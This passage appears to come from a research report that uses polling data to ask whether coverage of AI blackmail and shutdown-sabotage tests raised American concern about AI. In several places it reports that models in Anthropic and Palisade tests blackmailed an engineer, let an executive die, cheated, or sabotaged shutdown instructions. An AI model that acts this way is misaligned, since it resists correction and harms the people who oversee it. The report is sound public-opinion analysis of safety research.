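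News coverage of the June study included behavior worse than blackmail. Fortune reported that most of the models were willing to let a company executive die in one scenario, and quoted Anthropic's description of that scenario as "extremely contrived".

### The later waves of coverage

The blackmail test returned to the news several times. It reached its largest known audience on 16 November 2025, when CBS's *60 Minutes*, the most-watched news programme in the United States, included it in a report on Anthropic. The programme had 11.03 million viewers that night, according to The TV Ratings Guide (2025). Its average for the 2024–25 season was 8.32 million, according to *CBS News Flagship '60 Minutes' Closes 2024-2025 Season* (Lewis, 2025).

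Interest in AI probably explains little of the difference. The programme began straight after football coverage that averaged nearly 29 million viewers over the whole game and had 34.29 million in its last half-hour (Sports Video Group, 2025). Many of the extra viewers had presumably left the television on. Two weeks earlier, an interview with President Trump had drawn 14 million viewers, according to TheWrap's *Trump '60 Minutes' Interview Scores 14 Million Viewers, Biggest Audience Since 2021*.

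Eleven million viewers are about 4% of the roughly 265 million US adults, or slightly less if some viewers were children. The viewer count excludes people who later watched clips online. It also includes viewers who don't remember the blackmail, which was one item among many. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, the written version of the report, also covers job losses, biological weapons, Chinese hackers and possible cures for cancer. It reports that Claude no longer attempted blackmail when Anthropic retested it after making changes.

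People may have remembered the warning about jobs better. In spring 2026, Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) asked people to react to a statement from the same *60 Minutes* report. The pollsters chose the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

Green's *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral* describes a new round of "global alarm" about nine months after the system card, or around February 2026. This is one blogger's impression, and figures for shares or views would be needed to back it up. In March, Willison (2026) reposted a remark that a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team had made to the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus. The team member said the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people".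 By that account, the researchers wanted the story to change minds, mainly in government.

More news coverage followed on 3 April, when the OECD's monitor added an entry on Claude's emotion-like internal states. Anthropic had found that these states in Claude Sonnet 4.5 could lead to blackmail and cheating in high-pressure simulations.

On 8 May 2026 Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which attributes the behaviour to a gap in the Claude 4 models' safety training. That training consisted mostly of ordinary chats and included no examples of the model acting on its own through tools, as it did in the blackmail test. The researchers concluded that, in this unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from the text used in its original training. It treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected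 an AI in such a story to behave. It had "most likely" picked up that expectation from science fiction.

To test this idea, the researchers trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on invented stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, so the model had not simply memorised the right answer to the test.

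Euronews covered the findings three days later in *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026). The headline presents fiction as the only cause, whereas Kutasov and colleagues mainly blamed the gap in the safety training and considered fiction a likely source of the behavior that filled it. It is also much less frightening than the headlines of May 2025. People who first saw the story this way learned that the company had found a cause and perhaps a remedy, so more coverage could have lowered concern among some of the people it reached.

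The *60 Minutes* broadcast seems to be the only part of this coverage with a public audience figure. News sites rarely publish how many people read a particular article.

### How many Americans had heard

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) has the best data on awareness of AI in general. Pew asked 5,023 American adults how much they had heard or read about AI, and 47% answered "a lot", up from 40% in August 2024. The interviews took place from 9 to 15 June 2025, about three weeks after the blackmail headlines and just before Anthropic's second study.

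The 7-point rise is well outside the June poll's margin of error of 1.6 points, but awareness had been rising for years. The share who had heard a lot was 26% in December 2022, 33% in the summer of 2023 and 40% in August 2024, an average increase of 0.7 points a month over those 20 months. Another ten months at that rate would have brought it to 47% in June 2025, which is what Pew found. The trend is too rough to rule out that the self-preservation reports may have added a point or so, but it could account for the whole rise without them.

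Pew also asked people who had heard at least a little about AI whether it had been described as a bigger or smaller deal than it really is. Twenty-two percent said bigger, 38% said smaller, and 38% said the descriptions were about right. Since most of this group did not think AI was overhyped, they would have been a fairly receptive audience for an alarming story.

No public poll seems to have asked whether people had heard the blackmail story itself. The closest substitutes are polls about other AI news.

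One such story was Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports that 56% of 1,976 adults surveyed on 25 February 2026 had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, while 12% had heard "a lot". The dispute was still going on, so more people probably heard about it later.

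Even a month later, many voters had not heard of Anthropic. In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters in March 2026 which companies they had heard of. Of these voters, 47% said they had heard of Anthropic, 74% of OpenAI, and 96% each of Google and Amazon. Only 1.8% claimed to have heard of Moros, a company the researchers had made up, which is reassuringly low for YouGov's opt-in panel.

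Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic, and people with postgraduate degrees were 26 points more likely than those with a high school education or less. The blackmail story may have reached similar groups first, though people could know the story without knowing the company. HuffPost's headline, for example, named Amazon, not Anthropic.

Even shocking news about AI does not reach everyone. In March and April 2026, Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 adults how they felt about Grok producing at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, many without their consent, and more than 23,000 of children. In response, 13% said they had not heard about it. The true figure was probably higher, because the question described what had happened and did not ask whether people already knew, so they could express disgust without mentioning that it was news to them.

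The blackmail story was easier to retell than a dispute over military contracts but, unlike that dispute, it did not involve the President's administration. It seems plausible that between 10% and 45% of the public were aware of the story in the summer of 2025, and the available polls don't narrow that range much.

### The dilution sum

If only the people who heard a story change their minds, then

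change in national concern = share who heard the story × change in concern among them

If 20% of adults heard the story and concern among them rose by 10 points, national concern would rise by 0.20 × 10 = 2 points. The table shows the same calculation for several audiences, with all figures in percentage points.

| Share of adults who heard | A benchmark of that size | Concern among them rises by 5 | by 10 | by 20 |
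|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Viewers of *60 Minutes* on 16 November 2025 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 12% | Heard "a lot" about the Department of War dispute | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 20% | The example above | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 44% | Heard more than "not much" about the dispute | 2.2 | 4.4 | 8.8 |

Most of these changes are too small for a poll to detect. Even with two Pew polls that each have a margin of error of 1.6 points, the margin for the change between them would be about 2.3 points, so the 2-point rise in the example could be due to chance. The story could have made one in fifty American adults, more than five million people, newly worried about AI without the change showing up clearly in any national survey.

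Ten points is also a generous assumption, because people who follow AI news were the most likely to hear the story, and many of them had already made up their minds. Those who were worried before could not become newly worried, and some of the others may have noticed the word "fictional" and lost interest.

On the other hand, the sum leaves out indirect effects. Someone who never heard of the blackmail test may have a friend who became gloomier about AI after reading about it, or may have listened to a politician who was alarmed by the story. Such effects would take time to build up, and by then they would be hard to separate from the effects of other events in AI.

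If a poll in the summer of 2025 had asked people whether they had heard the story, it would have been much easier to tell whether the story raised their concern. In a poll of 1,000 adults where 200 said yes, the margin of error for comparing their concern with that of the other 800 would have been about 8 points, so a 10-point gap would have been large enough to detect. Pollsters could then have checked panel members' earlier answers to see whether those 200 were already more worried before they heard the story.

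## Repeated polls on general concern about AI

Five pollsters asked the American public a broad question about AI before 22 May 2025 and repeated it afterwards. Most of the later answers were more negative, as we would expect if the self-preservation reports had made the public noticeably more worried. But only two of the five pollsters repeated their question in the three months after the first report, and only one of those two found a change.

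### The questions and the results

Pew Research Center asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists the answers back to 2021. YouGov asks whether the effects of AI on society will be positive, negative or neither. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists all the options, from "very positive" to "very negative", plus "not sure".

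Gallup and Bentley University ask in a yearly survey whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Quinnipiac University asks about harm and good in people's day-to-day lives, with no middle option. Reuters and Ipsos ask whether people are worried about the increased use of AI (Reuters, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone … out of work*, 2026).

The table gives the percentage who chose the negative answer in each wave.

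| Interviews | People asked | Pew Research Center (probability panel) | Gallup (probability panel) | Quinnipiac University (random phone calls) | YouGov (opt-in panel) | Reuters/Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | | | | | 68 |
| 8–15 May 2023 | 5,458 | | 40 | | | |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | | 52 | | | | |
| 18–21 March 2024 | 1,145 | | | | 44 | |
| 29 April–6 May 2024 | 5,835 | | 31 | | | |
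| 12–18 August 2024 | | 51 | | | | |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | | | | 34 | |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | | | | 40 | |
| 3–7 April 2025 | 1,562 | | | 44 | | |
| 23–25 April 2025 | 1,100 | | | | 41 | |
| 5–12 May 2025 | 3,007 | | 31 | | | |
| *22 May: first blackmail report* | | | | | | |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 5,023 | 50 | | | | |
| *20 June: Agentic Misalignment* | | | | | | |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | | | | 47 | |
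| 8–11 August 2025 | 1,122 | | | | 45 | |
| 8–10 January 2026 | 1,133 | | | | 49 | |
| 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 | | | 55 | | |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | | | | 46 | |
| 4–11 May 2026 | 3,270 | | 39 | | | |
| 3–8 June 2026 | 4,531 | | | | | 73 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | 52 | | | | |

### Gallup, Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos

Gallup and Pew both polled in 2025, but only Pew did so after the first report. Gallup (2025) finished interviewing on 12 May, ten days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, so its 31% result predates the blackmail story. Someone who sees only the year on a chart could mistake that result for proof that the story had no effect.

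The Gallup series fell from 40% in Bentley-Gallup (2023) to 31% in Gallup (2024) and was still at 31% in May 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) puts it at 39%, based on the May 2026 interviews described in Gallup (2026). With samples of about 3,000, chance would usually move the result by 2 or 3 points, or somewhat more after weighting, so the 8-point rise is too large to be explained by chance. All of the rise came after 12 May 2025, which is consistent with the reports having raised concern. But it could have happened at any time in the following year, and it only returned concern to about its 2023 level.

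The Quinnipiac series has the same weakness, with just two waves listed, eleven months apart (Quinnipiac University, 2026). The share expecting more harm than good rose from 44% in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to 55% in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The printed margins of error are 2.5 and 3.3 points, but only the second includes the added uncertainty from weighting. If both polls are given the same allowance for weighting, the margin for the change is about 4.5 points, so the 11-point rise is too large to be chance.

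Some of that rise came from people making up their minds. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell by only 4 points, from 38% to 34%. Among people who gave an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose 8 points, from 54% to 62%.

The Reuters/Ipsos series is the least useful for judging the reports' effect on opinion, because it has a three-year gap with no reading in 2025. If the margin of error in 2023 was below about 4.6 points, as it probably was, the 5-point rise is larger than chance would usually produce. But much of the rise could have come before Claude Opus 4 was announced.

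### Pew's flat series

Pew's series is the strongest evidence against a large effect. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) describes the June 2025 poll, which began 18 days after the first blackmail report. In that poll, 50% of respondents were concerned, compared with 51% in August 2024. If the 2024 poll had about the same margin of error as the 2025 one (1.6 points), the true change was probably between a fall of 3.3 points and a rise of 1.3.

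This limits how much the first round of stories could have raised concern. If 20% of adults had heard the stories by mid-June and concern did not change among the rest, a national rise of 1.3 points would mean a rise of 6.5 points among those who had heard them. The effect could be larger only if something else reduced concern at the same time, or if far fewer adults had heard the stories.

The June 2025 wave was too early to capture any reaction to *Agentic Misalignment*, but the June 2026 wave could. Concern was 52% in June 2026, and the 2-point increase is within the 2.4-point margin of error for the change. Even at the top of that range, the study, the *60 Minutes* broadcast and everything else that happened in AI that year together raised concern by no more than about 4 points.

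Answers to Pew's question can change substantially. The concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, while ChatGPT was becoming widely known. That 14-point rise in less than eight months is larger than any change in the table.

Pew's question may be less sensitive to changes in opinion now, because about half of Americans already choose the most negative answer and the question does not ask how concerned they are. Someone who was slightly uneasy in 2024 and badly frightened by the blackmail story would give the same answer both times. YouGov's question separates mild from strong views. Between August 2025 and January 2026, the "very negative" share rose from 20% to 27% while "somewhat negative" fell from 25% to 22%, according to YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026). If the views of Pew's respondents hardened in the same way, Pew's question would have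 missed most of the change.

### YouGov's rising series

YouGov's results seem at first to give much stronger support to the claim that the reports raised concern. YouGov (2025) wrote that the negative share had "steadily increased" from 34% in December to 47% in late June. The late June wave was the first in the table to follow all three publications, and it started a week after the last of them.

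But the series was already rising before any of the reports. YouGov (2025) reported an increase of 6 points between December and early March. From March to late June it rose by 7 points. The second period was longer (about 16 weeks instead of 14), so the weekly rate was practically the same in both, at a little over 0.4 points.

In the April wave, however, from YouGov's *AI Uses* (2025), the negative share was only 1 point higher than in March. It rose another 6 points by June, so most of the March-to-June increase came in the nine weeks that included the reports. That 6-point rise barely exceeds the margin of error for a change between two of these polls, which is about 5.6 points. The positive share fell more clearly, from 36% in April to 26% in June.

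The fall in the positive share between April and June is probably the best evidence in any of the five series that the reports had an effect, but it depends heavily on the April wave. The positive share was 30% in March, 36% in April, 26% in June and 32% in August. People are unlikely to have had good reasons to change their minds about AI that quickly each time. It seems more likely that April's volunteers were unusually optimistic, June's were unusually gloomy, or both. However, a scare that faded by August would also produce a dip in June, so a short-lived effect is still possible.

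Comparing the later waves with the earlier trend reduces the dependence on any one poll. A straight line through the December, March and April results predicts that 45% would be negative in late June and 47% in early August. The actual figures were 47% and 45%, so on average the two waves after the reports matched the earlier trend. However, a line through three points is a crude forecast, and this one predicts about 55% for January 2026, when the actual figure was 49%.

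The trend may be partly due to its starting point. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (March 2024), 44% were already negative. The 34% in December was therefore a low point, and the 47% in June 2025 was only 3 points above the March 2024 level, well within the margin of error for the change.

It is unclear why the December figure was so low. YouGov chose its March 2024 respondents by matching them to a random sample drawn from census data, but it describes the selection differently for the later polls. It also weighted the later polls to the 2024 presidential vote. These differences could account for part of the 10-point fall, and opinion may also have softened.

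YouGov also asks how much people trust AI to make ethical decisions, which is closer to the subject of the blackmail story. The share with little or no trust rose from 58% in December 2024 to 65% in March 2025, and then to only 67% in late June. YouGov's *AI* (2026) reports 64% nine months later. I would expect these answers to shift if news of a model blackmailing an engineer had changed many minds, but 7 of the 9 points of increase between December and June came before the story was published.

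### Why the two series differ

YouGov asks for a forecast about society, while Pew asks how people feel about AI in daily life. YouGov also asks about AI's effects on people's own lives, which is closer to Pew's subject, and the share giving a negative answer to that question did not rise much. It was 30% in March 2024, 22% in December, 28% in March 2025, 31% in August and 28% in spring 2026. Americans may have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country while feeling much the same about their own dealings with it. Quinnipiac's 11-point rise counts against this explanation because its question is also about day-to-day life, although it has no middle option for people with mixed feelings.

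The middle options also differ. In June 2025, 38% told Pew they were equally concerned and excited, while 16% told YouGov the effects would be neither positive nor negative. Two polls from early 2026 give an idea of how much this matters. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report a separate Pew question about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years, which offered "equally positive and negative" as an answer. Of 5,119 adults, 40% said negative, 16% positive and 31% equally both. In March, a YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist* offered a similar middle answer, and 47% said negative, 16% positive and 27% equally both.

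In January, YouGov's usual question had produced 49% negative and 26% positive answers. Adding the "equally" option therefore seems to have drawn people mostly from the positive side and left the negative share almost unchanged. The added option does not explain why YouGov's panel is more negative than Pew's. The 20-year horizon or the difference between volunteers and randomly recruited panel members might explain that.

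YouGov's smaller samples also make its series noisier, with a margin of error of about 4 points per wave, compared with less than 2 for Pew's recent waves.

The timing of the polls probably matters most. Pew polled in August 2024 and June 2025, on either side of YouGov's December low. If concern dipped that winter and then recovered, Pew would have missed both changes. YouGov's series would also look flat if it included only the March 2024 and June 2025 results, which were 44% and 47%.

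### Adults under 30

Pew's total has held steady, but concern has risen among younger people and fallen among older people. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) divides the series by age. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share who were concerned rose 8 points among adults under 30 and fell 4 points among those aged 50 to 64. A year later, it had risen another 8 points in the younger group and fallen another 5 in the older one.

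The percentage of under-30s who chose the negative answer also rose steeply in the other two series with age breakdowns, as the table shows.

| Pollster | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup (each spring) | 30 | 27 | 36 | 47 |
| McClain and Park (Pew, each summer) | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| YouGov (March 2024, August 2025, January 2026) | | 29 | 44 | 56 |

These groups are small, with only about 150 people in YouGov's 2024 sample, so the exact figures are uncertain. But three pollsters with different questions and panels all found increases of at least 16 points since 2024, which is hard to attribute to chance.

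Young adults are also the group most likely to have heard a lot about AI, at 62% in June 2025 compared with 32% of people aged 65 and older, according to Kennedy and colleagues. They are therefore a plausible audience for the blackmail story, but their views had begun to change before it appeared. In Gallup's polls, the share of under-30s with negative views rose by 9 points between spring 2024 and 12 May 2025, and by 11 points over the next year. The reports could have contributed to the second increase, but so could whatever caused the first. Fears about jobs also grew quickly in this age group.

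### Outside the United States

The British government's tracker of attitudes to data and AI can't yet show whether concern changed after the 2025 reports. The interviews for the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI, Wave 4* took place in 2024, and there seems to be no later wave. Ipsos conducted interviews for *What the UK thinks about AI* from 30 May to 4 June 2025, just after the first headlines. The report calls British caution about AI a "consistent finding" but gives no earlier figures for comparison.

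Britain's Office for National Statistics ran a survey both before and after the reports. In August 2025, 41% of adults in Great Britain agreed that AI would benefit them, a share that ONS (2025) describes as "broadly stable" since November 2023. That makes a dramatic change in British opinion less likely. But people can expect AI to benefit them and still worry about it, so the usable evidence on concern itself comes from American polls.

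## Polls on human extinction and loss of control

Answers to a general question about AI don't show whether people are worried about their jobs or about a chatbot that blackmails its makers. Questions about human extinction and loss of control are closer to the subject of the self-preservation reports, although human extinction is far more severe than a model threatening to reveal an affair.

Comparable data are scarce because most surveys on AI measure opinion only once, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes. YouGov asked Americans the same question about extinction several times before the reports and at least once after them. No pollster seems to have published comparable results on loss of control from before and after May 2025.

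### YouGov's extinction question

YouGov asks people how concerned they are, if at all, that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". They can answer very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned, or say they are not sure.

The series starts with YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a poll of 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023. More than 1,000 technology leaders had just signed an open letter calling for a pause in some AI development, and the poll's previous question quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics thought this might have made people's answers gloomier, so YouGov ran a second poll a few days later that put the question about the pause after the one about concern. YouGov asked about concern again in November 2023. The later figures come from Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*,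 YouGov (2025) for March 2025, and YouGov's article on its June 2025 poll.

| Interviews | People asked | Very concerned (%) | Very or somewhat concerned (%) | Change from this wave to June 2025 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19 | 46 | −3 |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18 | 46 | −3 |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18 | 43 | 0 |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | 36 | +7 |
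| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 14 | 37 | +6 |
| *22 May 2025: first blackmail report* | | | | |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16 | 43 | |

YouGov may have asked the question again since then, but no one seems to have reported a later result with the same wording.

### Testing the rise from March to June 2025

The March and June polls each have a margin of error of about 4 points, so

margin of the difference = √(4² + 4²) = 5.7 points

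The 6-point rise is just larger than that. If concern had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 6 points about 4% of the time. Rounding adds to the uncertainty. YouGov publishes whole numbers, so the unrounded gap between the two samples could be anywhere from 5 to 7 points, and a 5-point gap would fail the test.

The extinction question was also one of 23 questions about people's opinions of AI in the March survey, counting each worry and each kind of trust separately. If YouGov repeated all 23 in June and no opinions had changed, we would expect about one to pass the test by luck. The chance of at least one passing would be 69% if the answers were unrelated, and somewhat lower in practice because people who are gloomy on one question tend to be gloomy on others.

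The case for a real change is stronger if we compare June with both of the waves shortly before the reports. Concern about extinction averaged 36.5% across December and March. Combining the two waves doubles the sample and reduces the margin of error to about 2.8 points. June was 6.5 points higher, with a margin of error of 4.9 points for the change. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. Concern about extinction was flat over the winter, so no earlier trend explains the June figure. In contrast, the share expecting AI to harm society was already rising.

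Something probably changed between March and June, even if it was only who answered the survey, but it is less clear that the reports had much to do with it. YouGov's article counts people who were "very" or "somewhat" concerned about extinction, but for other worries it gives only the "very concerned" share. That share rose by 2 points for extinction and by 5 points each for deepfakes, dependence on technology, lost creativity and less face-to-face contact. Distrust of AI's accuracy rose by 7 points, from 43% to 50%. I would expect news of blackmail and sabotaged shutdowns to raise concern about extinction more than concern about face-to-face contact.

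The March survey also found that 47% were very concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", which is closer to what Palisade and Anthropic tested. YouGov does not list this among the worries that had grown by June, so any increase was probably smaller than those it does list.

The same 1,112 volunteers answered all the June questions. If they were unusually gloomy, as their answers to the society question suggest they may have been, many of their other answers would be more negative too. The rises in several worries are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of rises in separate polls would be. However, the sample was not gloomy about everything, as only 31% of workers expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry, down from 48% in August 2024.

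The polls also show little sign of lasting fear. In March 2025, 22% of YouGov's respondents chose "scared" from a list of feelings about advances in AI, and 23% did the following spring (YouGov 2026). The share choosing "concerned" was 47% both times, even though more people expected AI to be bad for society in the second survey. As with the society question, a short-lived scare between the two surveys remains possible.

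### The choice of baseline

The change in fear of extinction up to June 2025 depends on which earlier poll is used for comparison, and each of three accurate comparisons gives a different result. Fear jumped from March 2025, after the blackmail story, but it was unchanged from November 2023 and slightly lower than in April 2023.

The most recent waves before May 2025 are the natural baseline, but older waves help show how much concern moves without a story like this one. Concern fell by 7 points between November 2023 and December 2024. The November poll had nearly 2,000 respondents and a margin of error of about 3 points, so the margin for the fall is about 5. The fall is therefore at least as well established as the 6-point rise that followed, and nobody seems to have attributed the fall to a particular piece of good news. The rise could presumably also have happened for no obvious reason.

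Part of the fall could come from changes in method. The polls of 3 April and November 2023 covered US adults, while the later ones covered adult citizens and used different weights. YouGov's second April 2023 poll also switched to citizens and got the same 46%, which is some evidence against this explanation, but that comparison doesn't cover the changes YouGov made after the 2024 election.

The share who were very concerned was 16% in June 2025, still below the 18% or 19% in each 2023 wave, so it provides even less evidence that the reports raised concern.

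### What "how concerned" measures

The concern question combines how likely people think extinction is with how bad they think it would be. A woman who puts the chance that AI ends humanity at one in a thousand might think of her grandchildren and answer "very concerned". Her neighbour might put it at one in three but answer "not very concerned" because he has decided there is nothing he can do about it. A pollster who takes concern as a measure of expected danger would wrongly conclude that she expects more danger than he does.

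In its second April 2023 poll, YouGov asked separately about concern and likelihood for nine possible causes of human extinction, and the results sometimes differed. For example, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI the figures were nearly equal, at 44% and 46%. The ambiguity between concern and likelihood may therefore not have mattered much for AI across the whole population in 2023, though many individuals could still have answered the two questions differently.

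An ambiguous question would not distort a trend if people interpreted it the same way each time, but a vivid news story might change how they interpret it. Someone who read about the blackmailed engineer could find a hostile AI more upsetting without thinking extinction more likely. Their answer might then move from "not very" to "somewhat" concerned, and the poll would show the same increase as if they did think it more likely.

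People also readily say they are "somewhat concerned." In the same poll, 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race, and one in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes listed. AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

Merely naming a cause of extinction seems to raise concern. YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race in general, before mentioning any causes, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. More were then concerned about extinction by AI, even though that is only one way humanity could end. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, in which a detailed possibility can feel more likely than the broader one that includes it.

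Concern about extinction and general unease about AI are also most common in different groups, so a rise in one need not mean a rise in the other. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and older. When YouGov asked about feelings in March 2025, the pattern was reversed, with 29% of under-30s choosing "concerned" compared with 66% of the oldest group. Frequent users of AI tools were more worried about extinction than people who never used them (63% versus 37% in 2023), yet in June 2025 about half of weekly users expected AI to be good for society.

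### How wording changes the level

Four polls after June 2025 asked Americans about extinction using different wording. In August, YouGov (2025) asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. In an October poll for the news site Yahoo, YouGov asked how likely it was that "AI will destroy humanity" (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025). Early in 2026, YouGov asked about concern that "a technology" would end the human race. The fourth poll, by the American magazine The Argument, appears in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026).

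| Interviews | Pollster | What people said | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27–30 June 2025 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 43 |
| 14–16 August 2025 | YouGov | AI is among the likeliest causes of extinction (up to three choices) | 16 |
| 23–27 October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53 |
| 18 February–1 March 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41 |
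| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27 |

Differences in question wording explain the changes in the last column much better than a real trend in opinion does. A real trend would mean that fear of AI fell sharply over the summer, more than tripled by October and then halved by the following June.

The August question limits how many causes people can choose, so someone who is quite worried about AI but more worried about nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic would leave it out. Among respondents, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 22% a meteor or asteroid. YouGov labels this a tracking question, so it has presumably asked Americans the same thing before. Results from early 2025 would be a useful second test of whether the reports had an effect.

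Britain has a public series on the same question. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports that 5% of Britons chose robots or AI in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. The last rise shows that answers can change a lot, but it came two years before the blackmail story, after the release of ChatGPT and public warnings of extinction from senior figures in AI. Although more Britons chose AI in 2023, they were no more likely than a year earlier to expect an extinction event in their lifetime.

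Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, cites a 2023 YouGov result of about 17% for AI, 55% for nuclear war and 38% for climate change. All three figures match the British poll. Comparing that 17% with the American 16% from August 2025 would therefore probably mean comparing two countries, and would not prove that American opinion had stayed flat.

The October poll produced the highest figure for extinction, probably partly because of its format. The "likely" and "unlikely" answers add up to 100%, so the results show no one as unsure. In March 2025, 15% had answered "not sure" to YouGov's question about concern. Excluding them would raise that month's result from 37% to 43%, the same increase as between March and June. The October question also covered any time in the future, so the "likely" answers could include people who expect extinction only in a thousand years.

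People may also have agreed with whatever prediction they were shown. In October, 63% thought AI would probably become so advanced that humans could no longer control it, while 61% thought it would probably never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% of respondents must have called both predictions likely. The two are in tension, though not strictly contradictory, since people can lose control of something less intelligent than they are. The conflict with YouGov's March survey is clearer. In March, 60% said that AI was likely to become more intelligent than people eventually or already had. Seven months later, a similar majority of YouGov's respondents thought the opposite was likely. It seems more likely that few people had a firm opinion than that so many changed their minds.

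YouGov's question about "a technology" is the closest match to its earlier series, and its 41% looks like a small fall from June's 43%. Logically, the broader question should get at least as many worried answers, because it covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI. But naming a particular cause can raise concern, so the figure for the AI question that winter could have been higher or lower than 41%.

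The gap between Yahoo/YouGov's 53% in October and The Argument's 27% is the most striking, because both polls asked about likelihood. The Argument interviewed registered voters and Yahoo/YouGov interviewed all adults, but that difference could hardly halve the result. A real drop of that size is also implausible, because most general measures of concern were flat or rising at the time.

Results differ again when polls ask for a number. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was about 1% and the median was about 15%. Someone who puts the chance at 15% can truthfully tell one pollster that extinction is unlikely and another that they are very concerned about it.

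Softer wording can produce much higher figures. A December 2025 YouGov survey found that 75% of British adults were concerned AI could pose "a threat to humanity", a phrase that includes threats that are never carried out or that involve no deaths.

### Questions that borrow from the reports

Two American polls used questions that seem to draw on the tests themselves. The first is Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which the Bullfinch Group conducted from 6 to 11 September 2025. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, published the results and presumably paid for the questions, since their labels begin with its initials. The Bullfinch Group asked 2,000 adults whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and gave as examples the development of biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons and "blackmailing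 users". Of the respondents, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

The result is almost no evidence of concern about blackmail. The dangers named in the question are only examples, so a respondent who fears AI-designed viruses but thinks the blackmail story is silly would answer yes, as would someone thinking of deepfakes. Respondents also need little conviction to agree that something "could" happen. And "used" suggests a person misusing AI, whereas in Anthropic's test the model blackmailed someone without being told to.

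Pollsters can measure the effect of a phrase by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. Here, one group could have been given only the weapons example, another only the blackmail example, and a third no examples. YouGov did this kind of experiment in its second April 2023 poll, which asked about support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% without any arguments, 61% with the technology leaders' warning, and 60% with both the warning and the critics' reply. YouGov concluded that wording made little difference, but each group had only about 330 people, so the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 7 points.

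The version with only the warning had also appeared in the first April poll, where it got 69%. The result for the same question fell 8 points in about a week, more than chance would usually produce. The surrounding questions were different and the open letter was no longer fresh news, either of which could explain the drop. Polls that repeat a question word for word may therefore still not be comparable.

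The second poll is from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) by the AI Policy Institute, which conducts polls and research on advanced AI for policymakers. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. It found that 86% agreed the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, while 6% disagreed. According to the report, the question refers to tests in which models sabotaged shutdown instructions.

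Respondents could agree without knowing about those tests or being worried about AI, just as most people would want an off switch on a lawnmower. In the same survey, 56% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, so at least 30% wanted the off switch without sharing that view. The question also did not mention any downside, such as slower development or a less useful product.

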